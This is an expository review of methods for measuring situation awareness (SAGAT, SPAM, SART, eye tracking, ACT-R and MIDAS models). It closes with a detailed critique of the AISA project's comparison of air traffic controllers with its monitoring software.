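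Suppose a program ran the same plant and answered every perception query correctly from its log. Based on the table, it would score 58 points higher than players whose screens were covered and 25 points higher than players who could still see them. More than half of its lead in the standard test would therefore come from the decision to cover the screen. The projection queries hardly depend on that decision and look like a fairer basis for comparison, but they are not neutral either. A program that controls the pumps could predict how much water it will miss by the end of the round by running its own plan forward in a copy of the simulation, while human players have to guess what they will do.

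### Questions with the display in view

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, leaves the display on and the simulation running while the operator answers questions. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when the work allows. Because the operator can look up the answer, accuracy alone would be a weak measure, so the main score is the time taken to answer correctly. A controller who already knows that two airliners will conflict says so at once, one who knows where to look needs a few seconds, and one who has lost track of the traffic has to search the whole screen.

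SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where information is, which is arguably part of an experienced operator's skill. But operators take questions when they are least busy, so the test may miss the moments when their awareness is worst. Nguyen and colleagues add that a question can direct the operator to something they had overlooked and so improve the awareness the tester is trying to measure.

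Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a 2021 systematic review and meta-analysis, and Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) published a separate meta-analysis of how well SA measures relate to performance. Green and colleagues conclude from these two works that both techniques are reliable and predict performance about equally well. Endsley invented one of the two, so it helps that a group that did not include her supports the same conclusion. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 265 effect sizes from 87 studies, reports only a moderate positive association between SA and task performance.

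SAGAT and SPAM could predict performance equally well and still measure different things. SAGAT might predict it partly because good operators have good memories, and SPAM partly because good operators know their displays. Gonzalez and Wimisberg cite supporting evidence from Durso and colleagues, who found that adding SA scores to a set of ordinary cognitive tests improved the prediction of performance only when operators could see the display during the queries. Scores from covered displays added nothing, perhaps because the cognitive tests had already measured the memory those scores depended on.

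This kind of evidence also requires test takers who differ. Researchers can correlate SA with performance because controllers vary in how much they know and how well they perform. Ten copies of the same traffic program running on the same data give identical answers, so there is nothing to correlate. To validate SAGAT or SPAM for software, researchers would need many different programs, or one program in many different traffic situations. They would need similar variety to check measurement invariance, the condition that a person and a program with equal SA have the same chance of each score.

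Response time is probably the score that transfers least well from humans to machines. Two traffic programs might both answer a query about a conflict in a fiftieth of a second, even though one had been tracking the conflict for several minutes and the other compared the two routes only when the query arrived. Both would receive the same SPAM score, far above any controller's, yet only the first would have raised an alarm without being asked. A language model's response time also depends on its size, the hardware and the length of its reply. A more useful measure for a machine is when it first recorded the conflict, which an engineer can often read from a log.

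### Self-ratings

It is much cheaper to ask operators how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the operator finishes the task and then rates ten items from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Wattearachchi and colleagues list them in three groups:

- Demand on attention (*D*): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply of attention (*S*): the operator's alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity.
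- Understanding (*U*): the quantity and quality of the information, and the operator's familiarity with the situation.

The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). If the tester adds up the ratings within each group, the score can range from −14 to 46.

In an invented example, one controller's ratings after a hectic shift add up to 17 for understanding, 16 for demand and 19 for supply, which gives a score of 17 − (16 − 19) = 20. A colleague in a quiet sector, who understood much less of what was going on, has totals of 11 for understanding, 10 for demand and 19 for supply. That score is 11 − (10 − 19), also 20, because the lower demand offsets the lower understanding. This is why critics say that SART largely measures workload, an objection that Green and colleagues call frequent.

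The evidence for SART is mixed at best. Green and colleagues report that it predicts performance significantly but weakly, and they cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley in which it did not predict scores on query tests. They also found that a similar scale for infantry, the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, did not predict performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues, however, gave both SART and SAGAT to 31 tablet users and found that the two were correlated.

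A basic weakness of self-ratings is that operators who have missed something usually do not know it, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. People who did well in a trial also tend to rate their awareness as good. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, participants with glasses complained less than the phone group that the interface drew their attention away from the real environment. They were also slightly more confident that they would notice unexpected changes there, although that difference could be chance, but their answers to questions about the environment were no better.

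Unlike a traffic program without language, a language model can take SART, and it will normally produce ten plausible numbers on request. But it learned to write from human text, including descriptions of busy shifts and of how hard people had to concentrate, so a rating of 5 for concentration may only be the sort of number a person would give. For alertness and spare mental capacity, it isn't clear what a correct rating would be.

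An experimenter could at least test whether the ratings are informative by having the model monitor the same traffic twice, once with current radar data and once with data several minutes old, and rate its understanding each time. If the rating dropped along with the accuracy of the model's answers, the rating would be of some use as a warning. If the rating stayed the same, the model would be no worse than many people, who also rate themselves highly when they are wrong. Either way, the model's SART total would not be comparable with a controller's, because seven of the ten items concern demand and attention.

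Alternatively, an expert can watch the operator and rate their SA. Observers have rated platoon leaders, for example, on a scale of SA-related behaviours, and Green and colleagues cite some evidence that these ratings correlate with query scores and predict performance. But the observer has to infer what the leader knows from what the leader does. Experienced soldiers can do this partly by knowing what they would have been thinking in the leader's place, a guide they lack when observing a program.

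### Performance and reports

Performance measures involve no questions. The tester counts hits, missed hazards or the seconds until an operator responds to an important event, and assumes that better awareness produces better results. One exception is the novice controller who understands the traffic but cannot act on it. Nguyen and colleagues add the reverse case, an expert who performs adequately despite poor SA.

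Performance and SA can also change separately. In Wattearachchi and colleagues' study, tablet users brought the robots closer to the target with each attempt, while their SA stayed about the same. Anyone using performance to measure SA would have concluded that it was improving. In another study cited in the same paper, pilots in a new fighter aircraft scored higher for SA on SAGAT but did not yet perform as well as they could have, partly because they had not adapted their tactics.

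When people work with automation, it can also be unclear how much of the performance is theirs. The robots in the tablet study ran their own search algorithm, so a good result was partly due to the algorithm. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than when they did some or all of the work themselves. If the automation performs well, the joint system's results may not reveal this poorer understanding until the automation fails and the operator has to take over.

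Unlike SAGAT, SPAM and SART, performance measures can be applied to a machine without changing the procedure, but the inference from performance to awareness that is used for people does not transfer to machines. In people, researchers have found moderate correlations between performance and awareness. Nobody knows how strong the link is for a particular traffic program, and there may be none for a crude avoidance device. A tester could learn more from events that the designers did not anticipate, such as an aircraft that stops transmitting its altitude, because these are harder to handle well with a fixed reaction.

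Green and colleagues propose another measure, which may suit comparisons better than they intended. Soldiers already have to report "essential elements of information", the facts about the enemy and the environment that their commander most needs. In a test where evaluators know the true facts, they could calculate what percentage of them an operator reported, how many reports were correct and how long the reports took.

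This method requires no freeze or self-assessment, and software that produces reports could receive the same list and marking. It would still favour software on speed, and a list of observed facts covers level 1 better than level 3. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the method, even for people. But it scores something that both the person and the machine would have to produce anyway, unlike recall in front of a blank screen.

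### Eye movements

Eye tracking continuously records where the operator looks and for how long, without interrupting the work. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviews how such signals relate to SAGAT, SPAM and SART. Green and colleagues conclude from that review that eye movements and heart activity can help assess SA, but that it is too early to recommend particular measures.

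The best-known difficulty with eye tracking is that people can look at something without perceiving it, as the truck driver at Kerang did with the flashing lights. Qu and colleagues found a related problem when they compared people using augmented reality glasses with people using phones. The glasses group directed about 30 percentage points fewer of their fixations (the moments when the eyes rest on one point) at the map. That should have left them more attention for the room, yet they answered questions about the room no better. Qu and colleagues think the attention went to the graphics drawn over the room instead. Without the SAGAT questions, researchers could easily have mistaken the eye data for evidence of better awareness.

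Eye tracking in the same experiment provided another possible measure of SA. Before the first stop, the glasses group's eyes jumped from point to point faster than the phone group's, at 189 degrees per second against 168. A statistical analysis linked the faster movement to the glasses group's better knowledge of where the robot was. With 28 usable recordings and many gaze measures to choose from, this result is worth following up but does not establish eye movement speed as a sign of SA.

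Gaze is informative in people because they see fine detail only near the centre of their vision and must choose where to look. A fixed camera records its whole image at once, and a radar feed has no gaze. The nearest counterpart is a log of which data the software received and which it used. The "look but do not see" problem still arises, because the software can receive a reading and then discard it as noise. An engineer can investigate this more directly than a psychologist can, because software, unlike a person, can be rerun with only that reading removed to check whether the conflict warning disappears.

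## Computer models of an operator given the operator's test

Psychologists and engineers have built programs that imitate human operators, including their forgetting, mainly to predict how people would cope with a new display or procedure before anyone paid for a full trial. Blanking the display can affect a program that forgets, though it has no effect on software that keeps a log. Researchers have given one of these programs a version of SAGAT, and others calculate a situational awareness (SA) score for the operator they imitate.

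### How a program forgets

Several of these programs run on ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. Wang and Pinto explain that a cognitive architecture turns a general theory of human thought into software, which researchers can program to do a particular job. ACT-R has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and the current goal. It stores facts in small units called "chunks" and uses if-then rules to determine what to do with them.

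Each chunk has a level of activation, which represents how well a person would remember that fact. Kim and Myung (2016), in *A Predictive Model of Situation Awareness with ACT-R*, describe how ACT-R calculates it. The main part depends on when the fact last came up:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^−*d* + *t*₂^−*d* + … + *t*ₙ^−*d*)

Each *t* is the time since one of the fact's *n* appearances, and *d* is the decay rate, which researchers almost always set at 0.5. In an invented example, a simulated controller read an aircraft's altitude 60 seconds ago and again 10 seconds ago. The activation is ln(0.129 + 0.316), or −0.81. If the controller then looks elsewhere for a minute, the activation falls to −1.56, and the altitude becomes harder to recall. A further term raises the activation of facts related to the current goal.

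### The simulated commander

Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez, in *Situation Awareness of Commanders*, used ACT-R to imitate an army commander during a battle. The battles took place in OTB, a simulator that real commanders and their staffs have also used for training. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the design as four modules:

- Recognition gathers information from the simulated battlefield and converts it into ACT-R's format.
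- Assessment keeps track of the location, type and condition of each unit.
- Prediction forms hypotheses about the part each unit plays in a plan, and estimates how likely a course of action is to succeed.
- Control selects actions that change the situation.

A real commander does not see the whole battlefield, so the simulated one relied on reports from other programs. Three "intelligence agents" reported the enemy units visible from their positions. Other agents reported on the terrain and the commander's own forces. The experimenters could make the intelligence agents leave out units or report them inaccurately.

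In one run, the simulated commander had to destroy every enemy unit without letting any withdraw. It compared the agents' reports with stored templates of enemy formations and chose the one that seemed to fit. It then added units to its map that no agent had reported, because the template included them. This is a reasonable imitation of comprehension, Endsley's level 2. Like a human, the simulated commander can choose the wrong template and add enemy units that do not exist.

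To test the model, Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez wrote another program that asked it eight SAGAT queries in two blocks of four. The queries covered the location and strength of friendly forces, the location of enemy forces and threats, the units destroyed on each side, and the template the enemy was using. They tested only levels 1 and 2, so they did not score the model's forecasts, even though it had a module for making them.

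The model scored 7 out of 8 when the intelligence agents were fairly reliable, with an omission setting of 0.35. It scored 5.8 when the experimenters raised that setting to 0.8 and also increased the other kinds of error. Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez plot the drop against omission errors, but they had also moved the agents, so the two scores don't show how much of the drop came from omissions.

The drop may also look smaller than it should because four of the eight queries concerned friendly forces. That information came from a different agent, for which the experimenters list no error settings. If the model answered those four queries correctly both times, its score on the enemy queries fell from 3 out of 4 to 1.8.

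More importantly for a comparison with people, the experiment varied the quality of the reports but not the commander's memory. Even software with a perfect memory would do worse with worse reports. Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez assumed that a real commander would have detailed lists of units on paper, so they let the model look them up. They do not say whether it could do this while answering the queries. If it could, its test was closer to SAGAT with the display left on.

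They planned to compare the model with human commanders "in the near future". In their later chapter, Gonzalez and colleagues report that they had successfully run SAGAT on the model but had not yet validated its cognitive side, which would require SAGAT data from people. They found realistic human data hard to obtain. Without a human score for comparison, nobody can tell from the score of 7 out of 8 whether the simulated commander did better than a person, worse, or about as well as an imitation should.

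### Later comparisons with human scores

Kim and Myung did collect SAGAT scores from people. Their 15 participants, none of whom had worked in air traffic control, spent seven minutes directing seven simulated aircraft to land safely at two airports. The task paused twice for queries. Participants averaged 59% on level 1, 63% on level 2 and 54% on level 3.

Kim and Myung then used ideas from ACT-R to predict these scores from video recordings of the participants at work:

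- For level 1, they calculated what share of a participant's looks went to objects that mattered for the goal.
- For level 2, they gave more weight to recent looks, since activation fades.
- For level 3, they took the pairs of aircraft that the participant compared and calculated what share of them might really collide.

Among 11 of the participants, each measure explained between 71% and 78% of the variation in SAGAT scores at its level. When Kim and Myung applied the results to the other four, the error was under 5% for levels 1 and 3 and about 13% for level 2.

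These relationships are strong, although 11 people is a small group. But no simulated controller did the task. The predictions were based on what the participants had looked at and compared, so the results show that people who attend to the right aircraft tend to answer queries about them correctly. A working model would have to select where to look without using a participant's behaviour. Kim and Myung leave that kind of prediction to future research. They also designed their measures for beginners, because an expert can sometimes forecast well from very little information.

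They describe one earlier study that came closer, by Liu and colleagues in 2014, which used ACT-R to calculate an overall SA score and checked it against measurements from an experiment. The study did not clearly separate comprehension from projection, so it gave no separate scores for the three levels. *A Preliminary Model of Situation Awareness in a Cognitive Architecture* presents a running ACT-R model that scans a display and remembers where objects are, and reports that it accounts for people's behaviour in two experiments. Remembering where things are is part of SA, but the objects in this model do not move, and constant movement is a controller's main difficulty.

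### Awareness as a number

NASA's MIDAS simulates a person at a workstation, such as a pilot in a cockpit, and calculates the person's SA continuously instead of asking questions. *A Computational Model of Situational Awareness Instantiated in MIDAS* (Shively, Brickner and Silbiger, 1997) defines SA as the proportion of the relevant "situational elements" that the operator knows. An element counts 20% if the operator has only detected it, 50% if the operator knows its general category, 75% for its specific type and 100% for its meaning in context. Shively and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested these percentages against data.

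Their example is the gunner of an attack helicopter. Possible targets and threats carry a weight of 0.6, and the battlefield and the helicopter carry the rest. Among the targets and threats, the gunner has identified one tank (0.75), missed another behind a hill (0), and is certain that a bulldozer is an anti-aircraft gun.

The model calculates two scores. "Perceived SA" is how aware the gunner feels. It leaves out the hidden tank and gives the bulldozer full credit, so targets and threats contribute (0.75 + 1.0)/2 × 0.6 = 0.53. "Actual SA" includes the hidden tank and removes the credit for the bulldozer mistake, so they contribute 0.75/3 × 0.6 = 0.15. With the other elements added, perceived SA is 0.82 and actual SA is 0.44.

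A simulated operator, like a real one, has access only to the perceived score. When the gunner scans the terrain and finds the second tank, perceived SA rises to 0.89 and actual SA to 0.69. Shively and colleagues give actual SA as 0.80 because they subtract only 0.1 for the bulldozer, although they had calculated that deduction as 0.2 and stated that it had not changed.

Separating the two scores is useful, but the formula penalises mistaking the bulldozer for a gun exactly as much as failing to notice it. Shively and colleagues themselves quote the saying that false beliefs cause more trouble than ignorance. Overlooking a bulldozer does the gunner very little harm, but a gunner who thinks it is a gun may fire a missile at it.

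Hooey, Gore and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Pilot Situation Awareness*, revised the calculation. For each of the pilot's tasks, an analyst lists *m* elements that the task requires and *n* that are merely desirable. Each element has a perception level *p*, which is 0 if the pilot has not detected it, 0.5 if the pilot has detected it and 1 if the pilot has comprehended it. Required elements count double:

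- Actual SA = 2 × (sum of *p* for the required elements) + (sum of *p* for the desired elements)
- Optimal SA = 2*m* + *n*
- SA ratio = actual SA ÷ optimal SA

In an invented example, a pilot has to stay clear of another aircraft. The pilot needs to know its position, altitude and heading, and would find it helpful to know its speed and the nearby weather. Optimal SA is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. The pilot has just taken in the position, altitude and weather, has only detected the heading, and has not noticed the speed. Actual SA is 2 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) + (0 + 1) = 6, so the ratio of actual to optimal SA is 0.75.

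The simulated pilot also forgets. An element falls from comprehended to detected five seconds after the pilot last accessed it, and to undetected after 300 seconds. If the pilot attends to something else for a minute, the position, altitude and weather each drop to 0.5. Actual SA is then 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the ratio is 0.44.

A model of visual attention partly determines what the simulated pilot notices. Christopher Wickens, one of the paper's co-authors, had worked on such models for years. In his best-known model, people tend to look at things that stand out, take little effort to look at, change often or matter for the task.

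Hooey and colleagues used the model to simulate a two-pilot crew approaching Dallas/Fort Worth airport. With ordinary displays and shared duties, the captain and first officer had almost equal SA. The researchers then gave the captain a head-up display, which shows flight data over the view through the windscreen, and made flying the aircraft the captain's priority. The first officer got a three-dimensional navigation display and responsibility for planning the route. The captain's SA for flying rose, and the first officer had higher SA than the captain for navigating and avoiding hazards.

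This result shows that the software works as intended, but it is weak evidence about pilots. Better displays led to higher SA largely because the analysts had already specified which displays were easy to read and which tasks each pilot should put first. Hooey and colleagues left a formal comparison with human data for later. They also acknowledge that the model covers only perception, even though its top category is "comprehended". But Kim and Myung credit MIDAS with predicting level 2 as well, so even specialists can disagree about which level a number represents.

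The same formula could be used on people, and Fortmann (2014) worked toward this in *Applying the MIDAS SA-Model to Score Human Operator Situation Awareness*. Finding *p* is difficult because, although MIDAS sets it for a simulated pilot, a tester has to infer it for a real one from something like eye movements or answers to queries.

### The argument from imitation

Based on these models, one way to make the comparison fair may be to build a program with human limits on attention and memory. SAGAT should then measure much the same thing in the program as in a person, and neither would gain points simply because its memory works differently.

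The argument depends on how closely the program imitates people, and matching their average score is not enough to show that. ACT-R has adjustable settings, such as the amount of random noise in activation, and a researcher could probably tune them until the program got the same total as a group of people. A harder test would be to fix the settings and change the conditions. In the water plant experiment, for instance, covering the display hurt perception scores far more than projection scores. A good model of those players should show a similar pattern without retuning, and should tend to miss the same queries they did.

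A model that passed the operator's test would be good evidence for a theory of how people keep track of a situation, but whether the program itself was aware would still depend on the definition of SA.

Success would also be weak evidence about software built in other ways. Suppose an engineer applied the MIDAS formula to a traffic program with a complete radar log and treated every stored item as comprehended. The ratio would always be 1, whether or not the program had detected that two aircraft were about to come too close. Adding the five-second rule would lower the score, but only by imposing a limit that the program does not have in normal use.

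Designers of operational software have good reason to leave such handicaps out. If the army wanted the simulated commander to advise a real one, an obvious improvement would be a memory that never fades. Each such improvement would make its SAGAT score harder to compare with a person's.

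## Experiments with people and machines in the same job

No person took the same test as the simulated commander. Two other research programmes put people and software in the same job. In the European AISA project, air traffic controllers in Switzerland worked simulated traffic, and the project's software later monitored recordings of that traffic. In Arizona, a computer program flew a simulated drone as one of three crew members, and researchers compared its crews with all-human ones.

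### How the AISA software monitors traffic

Before the AISA researchers had built anything, they asked in *The Proposal of a Concept of Artificial Situational Awareness in ATC* (Radišić, Andraši et al., 2020) to what extent human and artificial situational awareness (SA) are "even comparable". They expected the artificial kind to be much less comprehensive, but thought a partial version would show that the idea could work. Tomislav Radišić, the project's coordinator, told the SESAR Joint Undertaking early on that software could become aware of a situation "in a manner similar to a human".

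Two years later, the group's conference paper *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) described a system with three parts. A knowledge graph holds facts about the traffic, such as an aircraft's current altitude, the altitude its controller has cleared it to, and the altitude at which it must leave the sector. A reasoning engine applies rules that the group derived from expert knowledge of air traffic procedures to those facts. A machine learning module, trained on past traffic, predicts how close each pair of aircraft will come and when. The rules then discard predictions that would not interest a controller, such as a pair passing 25 nautical miles apart.

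Most of the rules are short calculations. To check whether a climbing aircraft will reach its exit altitude in time, the system calculates the rate of climb the aircraft needs and compares it with the present rate. An aircraft with 4,000 feet left to climb and five minutes to the exit point needs to climb at 800 feet a minute. If it is climbing at only 600, the system reports that it will miss its exit altitude.

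The conflict module works differently, because nobody wrote down how it should forecast. It was also the only part of the system that made mistakes in the comparison with controllers.

According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the software needs about five seconds to process one snapshot of the traffic, which is roughly the time between refreshes of a controller's display. But Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System* that the prototype did not run in real time. They also call human-level SA in an AI system "still an unattainable goal". Samardžić and Radišić co-wrote both papers, so they probably did not use "comparable" to mean that the software was as aware as a controller, although a reader could easily take the title that way.

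### Twenty controllers in an unfamiliar simulator

Twenty licensed controllers took part at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company. After a training session and a light warm-up, each worked four scenarios, for a total of 80 exercises. Samardžić and colleagues randomly selected 20 of the 80 for analysis.

| Scenario | Aircraft | Minutes | Planned difficulty | Exercises analysed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
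| Crossing | 24 | 15 | Several conflicts, one among three aircraft; one pilot flies past the cleared altitude | 6 |
| High traffic | 27 | 15 | A pilot does not follow the first speed instruction | 6 |
| Military | 32 | 23 | Two reserved areas open and close in turn | 6 |
| Short | 19 | 5 | A pilot does not descend when first told to | 2 |

The pilots were people at other consoles, who made these mistakes on purpose.

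The controllers knew the sector but not the simulator, so two experts stood by to explain its tools. The simulator lacked some of the safety nets in Skyguide's own system, and none of its tools could detect the speed deviation or the missed altitude in the crossing scenario. Each controller also had to do the work of a planner, the colleague who normally coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Sensors recorded the controllers' eye movements and other body signals, and the controllers had to rate their workload at regular intervals.

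Samardžić and colleagues warn against comparing the controllers' performance in these exercises with their performance at work. The warning applies equally to their comparison of the controllers with the software, which could at best show how the system did against controllers who had unfamiliar tools and no planner.

### The scores

The researchers chose five indicators of SA and defined what would count as a lapse for each side.

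| Indicator | The controller lapsed if | The system lapsed if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-compliance | No correction came within 30 seconds | No message reported the wrong route, altitude or speed |
| Transfer to the next sector | The aircraft reached the boundary without a handover or without clearance to its exit altitude | No message called for a handover two minutes before the boundary, or warned of a missed exit altitude |
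| Accepting a flight on the display | The controller had not done so 30 seconds after the pilot's first call | No message reported the call |
| Restricted airspace | An aircraft entered an active area | No message identified a route that crossed an active area, or one that could use a reopened area |
| Conflict | The simulator's short-term alert went off | The predicted minimum distance was greater than the actual one |

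They then counted occurrences and lapses:

| Indicator | Occurrences | Controllers' lapses | System's lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-compliance | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Transfer to the next sector | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| Accepting a flight on the display | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict | 78 | 16 | 10 |
| All | 1,496 | 43 | 10 |

By this count, the controllers preserved their SA in 97.1% of cases and the system in 99.3%. For conflicts alone, the controllers preserved it in 62 of 78 cases (79%) and the system in 68 (87%). Samardžić and colleagues conclude that human and artificial SA "share the same logic" and that the system could identify and make up for every human lapse.

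### Two different ways to lapse

A lapse meant that a controller had not acted in time or that the system had not issued a message. Suppose a controller sees at once that an aircraft has flown past its cleared altitude, but is talking to another pilot and takes 35 seconds to give the correction. That counts as degraded SA, even though the controller knew about the deviation. The system only had to report the deviation, leaving someone else to decide what to do and find a gap on the radio.

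The scoring can also overstate a controller's SA. A controller who sends an aircraft on a more direct route to save time may unknowingly resolve a conflict with another aircraft. No alert goes off, so the controller's SA counts as preserved.

The system had a stricter time limit than the controllers on two indicators. It had to call for a handover two minutes before the aircraft reached the boundary, whereas a controller could wait almost until the aircraft got there, and it had to report a deviation immediately instead of within 30 seconds. This is not much of a handicap for a program that only has to compare two numbers. The handover rule, for instance, produces a message when an aircraft is less than two minutes from the boundary, and the absence of that message two minutes before the boundary counted as a lapse. A correctly written rule will always pass. Samardžić and colleagues themselves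 take the absence of lapses on these indicators as confirmation that they had defined the tasks correctly. This is a useful check of the software, but it comes close to testing the system against its own rules.

The choice of indicators also favoured the system. The project had listed 57 monitoring tasks and automated 46 of them. For the comparison, the researchers picked nine, giving priority to tasks that could detect the five indicators. The 11 tasks that the software could not do therefore did not count against it. If all 57 tasks had counted equally, the system could have scored at most 81%. But the researchers also left out some very easy tasks, such as checking that an aircraft is holding its altitude, which would have raised the system's score.

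A more serious problem is that the scoring does not penalize false alarms. A program that predicted a minimum distance of zero for every pair of aircraft would never predict more than the actual distance, so it would preserve its "SA" in all 78 conflicts and beat both the controllers and the real system. If it also sent every other message about every aircraft all the time, it would have no lapses in 1,496 occurrences, but nobody could work with it. The AISA system did filter its output and was certainly not that bad, but the scores do not measure how much better it was.

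The criterion for conflicts is also unclear. Besides the rule in the table, Samardžić and colleagues give another in their text, under which the system lapses if it misses the pair altogether or predicts a distance greater than the required separation. The two rules can give different results. In the earlier example, the two airliners will pass 2.8 miles apart but are required to stay five miles apart. If the module predicts four miles, it fails under the rule in the table, because four is more than 2.8, but passes under the rule in the text, because four is less than five.

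Both rules also depend on how close the aircraft would have passed without the controller. In most of the 78 cases the controller had stepped in and changed the outcome, so the recording doesn't contain that distance. The researchers could have calculated it by extending the original flight paths, but they don't say whether they did.

The 20 exercises included 536 aircraft if all ran as planned, so the 533 occurrences for accepting a flight look like about one per aircraft. The 458 for non-compliance are harder to explain, because at most 14 of the exercises had a planned deviation, and the military scenario had none. Pilots may have deviated at other times too, but they are unlikely to have done so hundreds of times. Samardžić and colleagues count as preserved every instance that did not meet the conditions for a lapse, so most of the 458 were probably routine checks of aircraft that were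 following instructions. If so, the controllers' 96% on this indicator is not the rate at which they caught deviations. They left 18 deviations uncorrected, which would be about half if there were only 30 or 40 in all.

This would make the system more useful than it appears from the percentages, because it flagged deviations that controllers often missed. It would also mean that the simulator's lack of safety nets had a large effect. Samardžić and colleagues suspect it did, since controllers are used to tools that catch such deviations for them.

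Finally, the system worked from a recording, so it didn't have to separate traffic or answer pilots, and its mistakes had no consequences. A controller who deals with one conflict late has less time for the next, and may have made that one harder to solve. The system also benefited from the work of 20 professionals, who had kept the recorded traffic mostly in order.

### The statistics

To test the difference, Samardžić and colleagues calculated the percentage of preserved SA for each controller and for the system on each indicator, then compared the percentages with an analysis of variance (ANOVA). This tests whether the averages of groups differ by more than expected from the scatter within the groups. Its result is a number called *F*. The larger *F* is, the smaller the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

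For "indicator 1", the paper reports *F*(1, 38) = 4.098172 and *p* = 0.012658, which cannot both be right. With 1 and 38 degrees of freedom, 4.098 is the critical value, the *F* needed to reach *p* = 0.05, and a *p*-value of 0.0127 needs an *F* of about 6.8. Spreadsheet programs print the critical value in the same row as the calculated *F*, so someone probably copied the wrong cell. In that case the *p*-value may well be correct.

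The paper's tables list the indicators in different orders, so it isn't obvious which one is number 1. It must be non-compliance rather than the transfer of aircraft, because four lapses spread over 20 exercises could not produce such a small *p*-value. The other published result, for all five indicators together, is *F*(1, 198) = 4.074 with *p* = 0.045, and those two values are indeed consistent with each other.

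The second test treats 200 percentages as independent, but they come from only 20 exercises, each of which supplied five for the controller and five for the system. A hard exercise could therefore lower several percentages at once. The exercises may also represent fewer than 20 people. If the researchers drew the exercises at random within each scenario, they would on average have included only about 14 of the 20 controllers, some more than once. The *p*-value of 0.045 is just below the usual limit of 0.05, so a more suitable analysis might not find a significant difference.

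Even a sound test of this kind would not show that the scores were "comparable" in the sense of "about equal". A significant result means that the scores differ, here in the system's favour. To show that they were about equal, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept, then show that the true difference was smaller.

The controllers and the system came closest to doing the same work on conflicts. On the same 78 conflicts, the controllers had 16 lapses and the system had 10, but Samardžić and colleagues do not report how many conflicts had lapses by both. If none did, the difference could easily be chance (a *p*-value of about 0.33 on an exact test for paired results). If the controllers also had lapses on all ten conflicts where the system did, *p* falls to about 0.03.

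The overlap between the controller's failures and the system's matters even more to anyone thinking of using the system. If both failed on the same ten conflicts, a warning system would not have alerted the controller to any of them. The claim that the system can make up for every human lapse holds only if there was no overlap, so that one or the other dealt with each of the 78 conflicts. The recordings should show how many conflicts both failed on, and a four-cell table would have been enough to report it.

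### Questions for controllers and for the database

Besides measuring performance, Radišić and colleagues had planned to use two methods for assessing SA developed for air traffic control. In the first, an expert watches the exercise and makes up questions to suit the traffic as it unfolds, and the controller answers them while working. In the second, the controller fills in a ten-item questionnaire about their own SA after the exercise. The group would then write database queries to get the same information from the machine.

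This method is closer to a common test than the five indicators, because the controller and the software would both have to answer a question about the same moment. But the engineer who turns each question into a search may supply the understanding that the software is being tested for. Questions made up on the spot also vary between controllers, so total scores would not be comparable unless the software answered the same set of questions as each controller.

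*Deliverable 5.2*, the project's final report on the subject (Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), describes a comparison based on questions and reaches a more modest conclusion than the conference paper. Human and machine answers only partly matched on which aircraft were in conflict. Both missed some conflicts and reported others that did not exist. The machine was better at detecting unexpected or less obvious events, such as deviations from a clearance.

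Eye tracking showed that controllers with preserved SA fixed their gaze less on particular aircraft or conflicts and filtered out unimportant information better than controllers with degraded SA. The software can run its rules on every aircraft, so it has no equivalent of this sign of good awareness.

The project's sources differ on how well the system predicted conflicts. Häusler Hermann and colleagues give an accuracy of 70% and describe some of the predictions as inconsistent. The conference paper's 87% is the share of real conflicts that the system found, which ignores false alarms, so the two figures may be compatible. If, for example, "accuracy" meant correct warnings as a share of all real and predicted conflicts, then 68 correct warnings, ten misses and 19 false alarms would give 70%.

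However, in an interview with the SESAR Joint Undertaking after the experiments, Radišić said that the machine learning models had predicted all the serious conflicts, provided they had enough training data. He may have been referring to a separate test with more training data. The CORDIS summary singles out conflict detection for its high accuracy, but gives a figure of 70% a few lines later. The ten lapses in the published count are better evidence than either statement for the comparison with controllers.

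### Sharing the picture

AISA's aim was for controllers and software to work together, which does not require equal awareness. Häusler Hermann and colleagues report that in a second experiment, controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster when they received messages from the system. But the messages were spoken, and controllers already spend much of their time listening to pilots, so the messages distracted them and added to their workload. The system also forecast further ahead than was helpful. Early forecasts are good for planning efficient routes, but controllers have to deal with the most urgent problem first.

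Afterwards, half of the participants were willing to trust future tools based on AI, about a third were neutral and a fifth were negative. According to CORDIS, controllers also judged their own SA more critically when they knew about the machine's. The system might have distracted them and made them less aware, or its messages might have shown them what they had been missing. In the second case, their ratings would be lower but more accurate. Because the controllers may have changed their standard, their self-ratings with and without the system can't be compared directly.

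The project also used two ideas of team SA. In the early interview, it means the overlap between what each member knows, with the AI as a member. Radišić and colleagues suggest instead that no member needs the whole picture, and that the team should divide it according to each member's strengths, with enough overlap to be safe.

The controller and program that each scored 15 out of 20 score at least 19 as a team if we pool their knowledge, but only 10 or 11 by the overlap definition, because they have just six present facts and four or five forecasts in common. A designer could raise the overlap score by having the program report everything to the controller. The spoken messages did roughly that, and the controllers found it too much.

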